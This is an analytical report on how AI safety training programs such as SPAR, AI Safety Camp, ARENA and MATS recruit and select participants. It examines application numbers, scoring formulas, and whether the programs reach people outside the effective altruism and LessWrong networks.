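*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, suggests that participants may be less likely to stay in AI safety if their program is short or remote, or if it admits people who are not strongly committed to the mission. It adds that programs admitting less committed people have more room to change what participants do. If so, a program that took more outsiders could have a lower placement rate than its competitors and still bring more new people into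 the field. Donors who looked only at placement rates would undervalue it.

People who can afford it often give more time than the programs ask for. In a comment on an assessment of AI Safety Camp, a former participant described leaving a job and spending four months working hard on a camp project and learning the skills it needed. That person took BlueDot's course at the same time and went on to MATS. Participants who have only their evenings free may have to compete with people like this for the next position.

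Kairos now thinks its most promising participants, who in SPAR's case are roughly the top tenth, take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes this mainly to a greater sense of urgency. More of them are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries, even though SPAR's part-time format lets people keep their jobs and studies.

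### SPAR's surge in applications

SPAR started as a student program with 18 projects in its first wave. The Fall 2025 round had more than 80 projects, nearly twice as many as the previous round, and accepted 309 mentees, when SPAR had expected to take over 200. Spring 2026 had more than 130 projects, including about 45 on policy and governance and, for the first time, 11 on biosecurity.

Applications then grew much faster than projects. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

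Kairos also gave a figure of 1,500 applications, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,400. It appears in a comment correcting somebody's count, on an EA Forum page that also carries SPAR's last-day reminder for Spring 2026. The 2,400 seems to be for Spring 2026 too, since that would be six months before the latest round. The comment doesn't name a round, and 1,500 fits Fall 2025 better. With that round's 309 mentees, it would give an acceptance rate of 21%, between the 13% and 33% that SPAR published. Applications would then have gone from 1,500 to 2,400 to 6,000 in about a year. But 1,500 could also be an early count for Spring 2026, if many people applied at the last minute.

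Kairos says that many applicants attribute their interest to recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also finds that many more people now "just 'get it'" when it comes to losing control of AI.

This is the best evidence so far that SPAR's applicants include people whom the older networks did not recruit, because anyone can read about a new model in the news. But people who became interested through the news still had to find SPAR somehow, and a LessWrong reader who had put off applying for three years could also give Claude Mythos as the reason. Kairos gives no breakdown by channel. Over the same period, SPAR also added projects and covered more subjects, and Kairos supported many more university groups. Kairos does say that other organisations saw sharp increases too, which suggests that SPAR's expansion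 wasn't the only cause.

Kairos says that many of the new applications seem weaker, and that the number of strong ones has also risen, but more slowly. It doesn't explain what makes an application weak. Some weak applications may come from people who applied to everything they could find, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and others from capable people who don't yet know how people in the field describe their work. BlueDot's reviewers underrated some good applicants because their "path to impact" was vague, and SPAR's mentors could easily make the same mistake with someone who only recently became interested in AI safety.

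Getting into SPAR has probably become harder. It accepted about one in five applicants in Fall 2025, if the figure of 1,500 is right. With 500 places for 6,000 applicants, it would accept one in twelve. The larger pool may well include more outsiders, but how many of them SPAR admits depends on how mentors choose.

Kairos says it has also had to automate large parts of its operations and screening, but it doesn't describe the screening criteria. In a comment on its announcement, the organiser of a university AI safety group writes that Kairos screens strongly for people who "actually care about making AI go well", though probably more in some programs than in others. People outside the older networks can care about this too, but, as at BlueDot, showing it on a form is probably easier for someone with an AI safety group nearby.

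Kairos can expand further because Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to its programs, including SPAR. Kairos plans to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors, which would let SPAR run more projects. It has counted around 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after one of its programs.

### Forum posts and campus groups

SPAR advertises where people already discuss AI safety. It posted its calls for Fall 2025 and Spring 2026 on the EA Forum, and effectivealtruism.org has listed it as an opportunity. Few readers of these posts will be new to effective altruism. SPAR does not appear to have published data on how applicants heard of it, as BlueDot has for its course, so the share who came through these posts is unknown.

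University groups may reach further. Kairos also runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives the organisers of AI safety groups money, a mentor and contact with one another. The fellowship once supported 15 organisers per semester. In Fall 2025 it supported 65, at 51 universities in 11 countries, and it now supports more than 100 per semester. A group can introduce students to AI safety in their first year and tell them about SPAR when applications open, though Kairos doesn't say how many SPAR mentees arrive this way.

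Pathfinder groups can't account for all of SPAR's reach. In Fall 2025, mentees came from 55 countries and Pathfinder supported groups in only 11, so at least 44 countries had a mentee but no Pathfinder group. Mentees there must have heard of SPAR some other way, perhaps through a forum, a friend or a local group that Kairos doesn't fund.

It is harder to tell whether the groups are separate from effective altruism (EA). Pathfinder grew out of the program that the Centre for Effective Altruism spun off. When Covarrubias and Topaz announced that program's move to Kairos, they sought experienced organisers as paid mentors. Many people with that experience in 2024 had probably gained it in EA groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by a former EA community organiser, describes EA community builders as the closest thing to a pool of experienced recruits outside AI safety.

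There are also reasons to expect the groups to differ. A student can join an AI safety group without hearing about malaria nets or being asked to give away a tenth of their income. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most organisers study computer science or something close to it and want to become researchers. Their friends are probably other computer science students, many of whom would never have gone to an EA meeting. The overlap in membership might range from heavy at a university with a large EA group to none at a university without one, but nobody appears to have measured it.

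Ahmed's hypothetical student also started at a campus group, and Kairos can now support such a student at several points. Kairos funds the group, runs weekend-style workshops through the Global Challenges Project for people who are ready to change careers, and matches the student with a mentor through SPAR. It plans to start more groups at what it calls top universities. These would certainly reach students with no previous ties, but only at selective universities, and most of the people those students met in the field would have come through the same few organisations.

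### AI Safety Camp's small budget and wide range

AI Safety Camp had little competition when it started in 2018. A former participant recalls that it accepted about 80% of applicants that year, and thinks the rate was so high because almost everyone who applied was already serious about the subject. In 2018, people had to be quite involved in the older networks to know that the camp existed.

Later camps moved online and grew. Excluding project leads, the fourth had 32 participants and the ninth had 130. The organisers had trouble paying themselves as the camps grew. At one point they froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. During the ninth camp, AI Safety Camp warned that it might be the last. Five donors had offered $7,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund, but the camp would lose that money unless it raised another $21,000.

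One commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse to fund the camp, but said they didn't know what it was. The camp survived and ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025. Its organisers have proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, while Kairos now has about $25 million a year for all its programs.

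The camp also accepts an unusually wide range of projects. The ninth edition included one on copyright litigation. In the 10th, a team worked to expand PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The 11th included a plan for a YouTube channel of short videos. Ellen coordinates the projects on stopping or pausing AI, and according to the Manifund page he works with artists, environmentalists and activists. These people have their own reasons to oppose AI companies, and many have probably never read LessWrong.

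The camp's conceptual and technical projects have closer links to effective altruism and the rationalist community. Their coordinator has received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, and has worked on agent foundations, a branch of theory that developed largely around LessWrong. The camp may therefore be recruiting from two quite different circles. It publishes the names of its team members, but not how they found the camp or whom they knew before joining.

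### The external assessment

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the five programs to have commissioned and published a full outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, tries to estimate how many participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. Arb Research sent a survey to participants from every camp, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. It also looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online.

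Arb Research searched for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published at least once on either afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew from it. It then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety anyway.

| Measure | People considered | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
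| First publication on AI or AI safety after the camp | 101 from camps 4–6 | 21 | 20.8% |
| The same, without people who had earlier research experience | 101 from camps 4–6 | 8 | 7.9% |
| Said the camp was pivotal in starting alignment work | 24 survey respondents | 4 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming the camp changed nobody who didn't reply | 249 participants | 4 | 1.6% |

Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these and settled on a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. For a camp of 100 people, that would mean five to ten new researchers, costing about $12,000 to $30,000 each. The result surprised him because he had expected almost everyone to be on a path into AI safety already. An organiser writing for AI Safety Camp said they had commissioned the work largely to test their own beliefs, and that it had produced nothing surprising so far.

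Arb Research discloses an obvious conflict of interest in the assessment. Its two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in the community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. He used Leech as his example of a typical researcher the camp had produced.

Arb Research also warns that the camp "draws from people already interested in AIS" (AI safety), so a participant who started publishing after the camp might have done so without it. Of the 24 survey respondents, eight said the camp had nudged them in a direction they were already going, and four called it pivotal. Arb Research concentrated on the online camps partly because it thought the earlier, in-person ones had attracted an even more committed group. But it had no comparison with similar people who did not attend, and interest in AI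 safety was growing during those years.

The 7.9% also doesn't measure how many outsiders the camp reached. Arb Research looked at publications and research experience, so Marta, who had read LessWrong for six years, could count as new to the field. But its stricter figure excludes anyone with a background in AI research, even a machine-learning researcher who had never met an effective altruist or thought about safety before the camp. That researcher would be an outsider in the sense the field's critics care about, and the 13 people Arb Research removed from its count may include some like that.

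## ARENA and the case for recruiting people who already know the field

SPAR advises technical applicants to work through ARENA's curriculum, which anyone can do online for free. ARENA also teaches it in person to about 30 people at a time, and is unusually open about wanting applicants to already know something about AI safety.

The in-person program lasts five weeks. The first week, which is optional, covers the basics of neural networks. The second covers transformers, the design behind today's language models, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The third is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and the fourth is about evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. In the last week, participants do a small research project. They get travel, housing and meals but no stipend, according to ARENA's call for its ninth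 round, which ran in October and November 2026.

Someone who doesn't get a place can still study the material, but misses the program's other benefits. Participants in the eighth round guessed that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn it alone. One told ARENA that the program's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Participants also ate lunch and dinner with researchers from other organisations, and 12 of the 26 named personal connections among their most valuable gains.

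### The application

Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an online interview. In all four rounds from April 2025 to June 2026, ARENA mainly looked for people who were likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development, and who had the technical aptitude for the work, especially in programming.

Someone new to AI safety can do as well as anyone else on ARENA's coding test, but the application form is harder for them. In early 2025, a person who had applied for the fifth round complained about two of the form's questions in a comment on ARENA's call for applicants. One was about how an AI safety research agenda could fail, and the other required applicants to make sense of a paper full of AI terms. The applicant had finished everything else in about 30 minutes, but thought that even half-decent answers to those two questions would take more than 90 minutes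 of research.

ARENA replied that it wanted evidence of "substantial engagement with AI safety agendas", and that neither question should take hours "if you're engaged consistently on LessWrong/Alignment Forum" (the Alignment Forum is LessWrong's companion site for technical research). ARENA had aimed these two questions at people who read the forums, though it didn't require anyone to read them.

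The form also comes before the coding test, so a strong programmer who has never read about safety agendas may not get the chance to show their ability. ARENA may have changed the questions since then. In its call for the ninth round, ARENA says it looks for no single profile but still likes to see a "solid understanding of how you might best contribute to technical AI safety". This is similar to BlueDot's question about an applicant's "path to impact".

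ARENA also limits who hears about the program. It says it advertised the last three of those rounds in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack groups and its own mailing list, to reach people with "some degree of prior familiarity with AI safety". It also posts its calls on the EA Forum. Anyone can look at the job board, and many of its users probably care more about finding work than about effective altruism. But an engineer who has never come across any of these channels would have to hear of ARENA from a friend or find it by luck.

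### Four cohorts

Applications rose from about 370 for the seventh round, which began in January 2026, to 571 for the eighth, which began in May. The number of participants already in AI safety work or fellowships rose from 3 of 29 to 8 of 26, while the number of software engineers fell from 7 to 1. The table also includes the two rounds from 2025.

| Round | Applications | Participants | Already in AI safety | Software engineers | Held or pursuing a doctorate |
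|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, April–May 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Sixth, September–October 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Seventh, January–February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Eighth, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 8 | 1 | 12 |

The two 2026 rounds are weak evidence that ARENA is recruiting more people from within the field. ARENA counted "AI safety researchers" in the seventh round. In the eighth, it counted people in "AI safety work or fellowships", including independent researchers and people who had just finished another program. In the seventh round, such people might have been counted as students or under "other", and ARENA listed one effective altruism field-builder separately. The fall in software engineers is also smaller than it looks. Four people in the eighth round had worked as engineers for more than a year, compared with seven in the round before.

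Both cohorts are also very small. If they had come at random from the same pool, a gap as large as the one between 3 of 29 and 8 of 26 would still appear about 9% of the time. The earlier rounds make a steady trend look even less likely, since ARENA counted eight alignment researchers among the 28 participants in the fifth round and only one among the 27 in the sixth. Over the four rounds, 20 of 110 participants (18%) were already in the field.

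The remaining four-fifths weren't necessarily outsiders, since someone can be an insider without having a job or fellowship in AI safety. ARENA's sixth cohort varied a lot in age and occupation, from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software, consulting and academia. But ARENA says in its report on that round that it favoured people who could show substantial engagement with technical AI safety, whatever field they came from.

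ARENA sometimes chooses people who don't need recruiting, which does nothing to bring new people into the field. Six participants in the eighth round already had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the program started. For the fifth round, ARENA selected more experienced people because they could contribute "in the very near future". This makes sense for a course that teaches skills, since a researcher who joins a safety team soon after the course can use what they learned right away, while a newcomer may need another year and two more programs first.

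### Newcomers from other sciences

The eighth round also provides the best evidence that ARENA reaches people outside AI safety. Twelve of its 26 participants held or were pursuing doctorates, and the academics' fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA says that a significant proportion of the doctoral candidates it accepted came from outside AI safety. Many hoped to leave academia to work in AI safety.

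ARENA's surveys support this account. On arrival, participants in the eighth round rated their confidence that AI safety was right for them at an average of 7.4 out of 10, compared with 8.3 in the seventh. They also rated themselves lower in reinforcement learning (3.0 against 4.0) and evaluations (3.7 against 4.5). People who had spent years preparing for a career in AI safety would probably have been surer of their choice and more familiar with these subjects. By the end, average confidence was 8.7 in both rounds, so it rose more in the eighth.

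ARENA deserves credit for taking these people and accepting that they would need more teaching. But some of them may have been like Marta, the invented physicist, who already knew LessWrong when she was new to AI safety research and might have enjoyed the questions about safety agendas.

Some participants do seem to have had few personal ties to the community. After the seventh round, ARENA reported that a few had never before been somewhere they didn't feel alone in their interest in AI safety. These people may have read the forums for years without meeting anyone who shared their concerns, in which case they would have been socially outside the community but already familiar with its writing.

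### Why more applicants need not mean more outsiders

ARENA advertised its eighth round through similar channels to its seventh, so the 200 or so extra applicants may have come mostly from the same circles. Those circles were growing as BlueDot trained thousands of people and more universities started AI safety groups. Wider public interest in AI may also have led some people outside those circles to the 80,000 Hours job board. Data on how applicants heard of ARENA could help show where they came from, but none of its four reports includes any.

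ARENA also selected about the same number of people in both rounds, 34 in the seventh and 35 in the eighth, so the share of applicants it selected fell from about 9% to 6%. (One passage in the eighth-round report gives 30 offers, but 35 fits better because 27 people started and eight others could not attend.) Even if all 200 extra applicants had been outsiders, ARENA could have filled every place with the kind of people who had applied before.

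Tougher competition may even reduce the number of outsiders who get in. Suppose two applicants do equally well on the coding test, but one has also taken a BlueDot course and written a post about interpretability. ARENA can take both when it has plenty of places, but when there are 16 applicants for each place, that extra evidence of interest could easily decide who gets in, and an outsider is less likely to have it.

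### The worry about speeding up AI

ARENA has good reason to care about applicants' motivation. Participants build a version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, and learn how to train models with reinforcement learning and how to build agents. An AI company could use these skills to make its next model more powerful, which people in the field call advancing "capabilities". If ARENA advertised a free machine-learning course in London with housing included, many people with no interest in safety would apply.

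MATS faced the same problem in 2023, when critics said AI safety's "mass movement building" was growing the field too fast. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, MATS responded to worries that training programs might produce more researchers than there were jobs, help companies build more powerful AI, or fill the field with people who were naive or deferred too much to their mentors.

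MATS agreed that these concerns were real and described narrow recruitment as part of its response. It advertised mainly by word of mouth, on job boards and forums connected to AI safety or EA, and in Slack groups. MATS wrote that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities". It also deliberately made itself less attractive by paying much less than an industry internship, asking difficult questions about AI safety and requiring applicants to know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals.

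MATS's own numbers, however, give little support to such caution. It estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. At five to one, a program does more good than harm as long as fewer than five in six of the people it adds to AI research go into capabilities; at ten to one, the limit rises to ten in eleven. MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would add even one to five capabilities researchers. On these figures, it could have recruited far more broadly, lost many people to AI companies and still done more good than harm.

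The estimate was only a guess, based partly on MATS's claim that most capabilities researchers worked on "pointless stuff like image generation". An ARENA graduate who joined a leading company's reinforcement-learning team in 2026 would probably do more to speed up AI than the typical researcher MATS had in mind. If such a person does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, ARENA should be very selective about applicants' motivation.

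MATS also argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, so training them added little to capabilities. That argument is most convincing for people who already work in machine learning. If an epidemiologist learns to train models at ARENA and then joins an AI company, the company gains someone it wouldn't otherwise have had. In this respect, machine-learning engineers are among the safest people to train, even if they have no ties to effective altruism. Programs worried about capabilities therefore have reason to check what applicants intend to do, but that worry is a poor reason to prefer applicants from the older networks.

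MATS had already started to broaden its advertising in 2023. It posted on Twitter and was mentioned on the YouTube and TikTok channels of AI safety video maker Rob Miles. It expected average applicant quality to fall somewhat, but had not yet seen many applicants from these sources. It also wanted more senior researchers, and admitted that it was relying on the AI safety community to reach them, but the community did not seem to be doing this well enough. By 2026, MATS was advertising to mathematicians and linguists and no longer required prior AI safety experience, while ARENA has stayed closer to MATS's 2023 approach.

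### Does prestige attract the wrong people?

In a late 2025 post called *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that the field should grow faster. He wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. If outreach attracted many weak candidates, funders could set high standards for grants, programs like ARENA and MATS could set high standards for admissions, and forums could moderate more strictly. He thought growth might not lower average quality, because most smart people don't work on AI safety. Even if it did, he expected the larger field to achieve more in total. Kidd acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since he runs one of the programs that would grow.

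A commenter who had helped judge grant applications for the Long-Term Future Fund replied that strict filtering creates a problem Kidd had missed. When the field rejects people who feel it owes them a place, they learn what selectors look for and try to imitate it, and some may work to lower the standards. The commenter compared this to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, and thought elite universities had come under similar pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

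Kidd answered that MATS had raised its admissions bar in every program for four years and that he felt little pressure from the people it turned down. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But the commenter thought that the typical participant had become worse over the last few cohorts and that half of participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Machine-learning jobs at AI companies are among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world, so a program that leads to them will attract people who mainly want those jobs.

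Kidd accepted that the falling acceptance rate doesn't settle this. It could mean that MATS had become better at choosing from a larger pool, or that more people were applying for the prestige. Kidd also said that mentors' ratings of participants had gone up, but the commenter suspected that this was because MATS had recruited mentors who cared mainly about machine-learning skill. Kidd rejected the claim about half the participants, but agreed that the average participant now spends more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, which he thought was good. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what makes a good safety researcher, and participants could have become both better at experiments and less interested in AI risk.

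If the commenter is right, narrow advertising might help a little, because fewer people looking for a prestigious job would hear of the program. It can't help much once a program is well known. ARENA advertises in its calls for applicants that alumni have gone on to MATS and to safety organisations such as Apollo Research and METR, and an ambitious student will notice that without belonging to any community. The student can also prepare for questions about safety agendas, since the research is public and a chatbot can quickly summarise it. As more people apply for the prestige, knowing the right vocabulary becomes weaker evidence that an applicant cares about the problem, but not knowing it remains just as much of an obstacle for sincere applicants.

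A more practical argument for keeping recruitment narrow is that it saves applicants time. ARENA says its application form should take no more than 90 minutes. If every applicant to the eighth round had taken that long, they would have spent about 850 hours in total, more than 90% of it on applications that were rejected. Advertising to 5,000 people who have little chance of getting in would waste many more hours. ARENA could reduce this waste by putting the coding test first and marking it automatically, but people who can't pass it would still have to take it.

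### What narrow recruitment may cost

One drawback of recruiting people who already know the field is that it misses others who could contribute. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes a shortage of people in the field alongside "countless stories" of mid-career professionals who want to join it. Coefficient Giving, which funds ARENA, also wants the field to build more capacity. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of its staff argues that many people now joining the larger safety organisations would have more impact by starting or joining groups that train and recruit others. This argument supports having more programs like ARENA, though they could all recruit from the same places.

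*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as policy, law, technology and healthcare. Most had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and mentoring. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand", and seven of the 18 could no longer justify the effort.

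Five of the interviewees on the hiring side said that questions meant to test applicants' values actually measured their familiarity with the community. The signs of good values included attending certain events, taking part in certain programs and using the right vocabulary. Somebody who has spent 15 years running hospitals will have little of this to show, however much they worry about AI. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had met the opposite problem, in which people stereotyped the outsider's field. Several had told the commenter that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

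These interviews are about jobs, many in operations and management, so they can't show that ARENA turns away good applicants. Most of the professionals came forward because of an earlier EA Forum article, so the sample probably leaves out people who have never encountered the older networks. Many of the interviewees don't write code, so ARENA would have had to reject them anyway. But ARENA's reply to the applicant in 2025 suggests that it too has treated familiarity as a sign that someone cares.

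Familiarity with the field is some evidence of motivation. Someone who has spent a year reading about interpretability in their spare time is probably more serious than someone who discovered the subject last week. But familiarity also depends on how early a person happened to hear about AI safety and whether they had the free time to follow it up. An engineer who read about an AI accident in a newspaper last month and has worried about it since might be just as committed.

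Narrow recruitment can also leave a field with shared blind spots. Transformer writes that young AI safety researchers can get training, find funding and publish their work without leaving the field's "ideological island". ARENA's participant feedback suggests how this might happen. One participant in the eighth round enjoyed spending so much time with "value-aligned people", a phrase common in effective altruism. Another valued "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". That is sensible for a newcomer, but if everyone there learned what was important from the same forums, nobody is likely to point out what is missing from them.

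MATS's third worry in 2023 was almost the reverse, that newcomers would be too quick to accept what their mentors told them. Both sides fear that people in the field won't think for themselves, but they disagree about who is most likely to cause this. Newcomers may defer because they know too little to argue, while somebody who has read LessWrong for six years may have absorbed its assumptions long before applying. Newcomers with expertise of their own seem the best protection against both problems. For example, a particle physicist who may know little about AI safety will still know a lot about when to trust a statistical result.

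ARENA might be able to test motivation in a way that depends less on prior exposure by giving every applicant the same short introduction to a research agenda and asking how the agenda might fail. Regular LessWrong readers would still have an advantage, but a clever newcomer could give a good answer in the time allowed. *AI safety is maturing* reports that, according to several people interviewed, a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in a few weeks, though technical work may take longer. BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours, while becoming a good programmer takes years. ARENA would therefore lose little by choosing people for their programming skill and teaching them more about AI safety.

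ARENA can reasonably reply that BlueDot already does this teaching, so outsiders can take a BlueDot course first and apply to ARENA later, and for some people this surely works. But ARENA's reach then depends on BlueDot's, and BlueDot has drawn many participants from the older networks. If ARENA favours the graduates who have stayed most engaged with the forums, its share of insiders could be even larger than BlueDot's.

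## MATS: who applies and what selection rewards

There is far more data on who applies to MATS and who gets in than there is on applicants to the other four programs. Most of it comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 that use anonymised records from five cohorts. The collection is unsigned, and parts of it read as if software wrote them. MATS does not appear to have confirmed it publicly, but it almost certainly came from inside the organisation, because it uses internal records and recommends changes to the next round of selection. It is also consistent with what MATS has published elsewhere. It reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%, and MATS tells prospective applicants that about 4–7% of them get in.

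The tables in the collection are more reliable than the text around them. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* states that applicants with the lowest scores almost never succeed at the final stage, but the table on the same page shows that mentors chose 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth. The text and tables disagree on several other points too.

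### Who applies

The table below combines application totals from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* with gender data from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Women, among applicants whose gender is known |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth, summer 2024 | 1,184 | — |
| Seventh, winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% |
| Eighth, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% |
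| Ninth, winter 2026 | 1,296 | 29% |
| Tenth, summer 2026 | 2,210 | 31% |

Applications rose two and a half times between the seventh and tenth cohorts, but MATS gets more applications in summer than in winter. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, they rose 87%. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports 429 applicants for the fifth cohort, so the total grew about fivefold in two and a half years. Transformer reported a much larger rise, twentyfold in three years, possibly because it included people who never finished the form, or a later round.

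An easier application may also explain some of the growth in 2026. MATS shortened the form for the summer cohort and said that most applicants finish it in one or two hours. This probably helps outsiders a little, since people who have only just heard of the program are less likely to spend a weekend applying.

The share of applicants who are women has risen steadily, although gender is missing for about four in ten. Women have done about as well as men in selection. In summer 2026, 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men got an offer or a place on the waiting list, but women did slightly better than men in the seventh and ninth cohorts. These figures don't measure applicants' ties to effective altruism or LessWrong.

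Among applicants for summer 2026, 567 (26%) had applied to MATS before. Some of them may have had no ties to the field when they first applied, but they knew of MATS before the 2026 publicity.

The tables don't show how applicants heard of MATS. The tagged links in its later advertisements should let MATS count the mathematicians and linguists who applied through them, but it does not appear to have published the counts.

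### What MATS tells applicants

MATS welcomed applicants of any background and level of experience on its summer 2026 page. In a January 2026 recruitment post on the EA Forum, MATS said that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, and that about half of its fellows are international. In 2023, MATS also began aiming more of its advertising at AI safety student groups.

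MATS's advice on getting in is more demanding. It expects applicants to already know the field's aims and its main accounts of how AI could cause harm. It says the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", a record of research or relevant skill, and credible references. It also encourages people to connect with the alignment community by joining SPAR or ARENA, posting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or applying for a desk at a shared office in Berkeley or London. For careers, MATS recommends 80,000 Hours and an effective altruist opportunities board, but also services for experienced professionals and for people from underrepresented backgrounds.

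This is probably good advice for anyone who wants a place. But, as with SPAR's advice, an outsider who followed it would look like an insider by the time they were admitted, even if they first heard of LessWrong from the advice page.

Applicants also have to be accepted by a particular stream, a mentor or research group that selects its own fellows. Some streams in summer 2026 cared mostly about academic skill. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, wanted a strong background in mathematics. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, expected an applicant's fit to be roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A stream on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, wanted people already interested in AI safety and preferred those who knew the control literature. A mathematician who had never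 read about AI safety would therefore have had a much better chance with some streams than with others.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026, when MATS added a central review for its tenth cohort. Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then graded the remaining applications. MATS used the scores to decide who could apply to streams. Each stream then "ranked" applicants, meaning it put those it wanted on a preference list. The figures are from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

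| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on the waiting list. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted their offers.

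MATS rejected 1,187 people based on their central score, more than half of all applicants. Including the first screen, it rejected 1,399 people before the streams could review them. The exact number is uncertain because the page on stream matching lists 1,059 people at stream review rather than 804. On either count, MATS's central review rejected more applicants than the mentors did.

The share of applicants who received an offer also varied by track. It was 6.4% among those who chose the empirical track (experiments on AI systems), 5.2% for theory, and 3.8% for policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so an offer might have come through another one. Policy is the natural choice for a lawyer or civil servant, so its lower rate matters for people from outside computer science.

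Policy applicants also need a research record. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a separate score for them that replaces technical skill with analytical communication. In the policy and governance review, 91 applicants had low scores for research, and no stream ranked any of them. A diplomat with 20 years' experience but no research would therefore have had very little chance, whether or not they had attended an EA conference.

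### The scoring formula

For the empirical track, MATS calculated each applicant's score as follows:

Score = 0.50 × research × relevance + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skill is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is a multiplier based on how closely the applicant's research experience matches the streams they applied to. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

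Suppose three applicants each score 4 for research, technical skill and soft skills. The applicant with direct experience gets 2.0 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 4.0. Adjacent experience lowers the research part from 2.0 to 1.7, for a total of 3.7, and distant experience lowers it to 1.2, for a total of 3.2. The applicant with distant experience would need about 2.3 more points for technical skill to make up the 0.8 difference.

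Most real applicants scored much lower than 4, so the penalty took fewer points from them, but it could still decide whether they reached stream review. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average score of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached stream review and 1.78 among those the score had filtered out. An applicant with a research score of 2.5 would lose 0.5 points for having only distant experience, which is most of the 0.68-point gap between those averages.

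The multiplier measures research fit, not community membership. An ecologist who had run an EA group for years would probably get 0.60 for an interpretability stream, while a neural network specialist who had never heard of effective altruism could get 1.0. Marta, the invented particle physicist, would get no credit for her six years on LessWrong. The multiplier may still favour insiders indirectly, because people who have already done AI safety research usually have directly relevant experience, and many people get that experience through programs like SPAR.

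MATS chose the weights by judgment, and its *Are the composite weights right?* tests them by calculating which weights would have best predicted the streams' choices. Research kept the largest weight, rising from 50% to 57% of the total. Mathematics rose from 7% to 23%, and machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. Changing the relevance multipliers made almost no difference to the predictions.

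This suggests that the central score undervalues people like mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who may have little experience of training models. Mentors seem to want their skills more than their scores would suggest. But the test used only 480 applicants, all of whom had already reached stream review, and a stream had ranked just 65 of them. It also tested what mentors choose, which may differ from what makes a good researcher.

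Applicants could bypass the score in a few ways. MATS let 14 people through because they were in the top tenth on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had come through the normal route. A test that doesn't depend on résumés could therefore help good coders with unusual backgrounds.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process. In winter 2023–24, he took 30 people into a month of remote training that ended with a research sprint, and ten of them went on to the main program. Of the trainees who applied for summer 2026, 14 had failed the central review, but streams ranked eight of them, possibly through Nanda's own process. A trial like this lets newcomers show how fast they learn, but they first have to get into the training.

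### Do insiders have an advantage?

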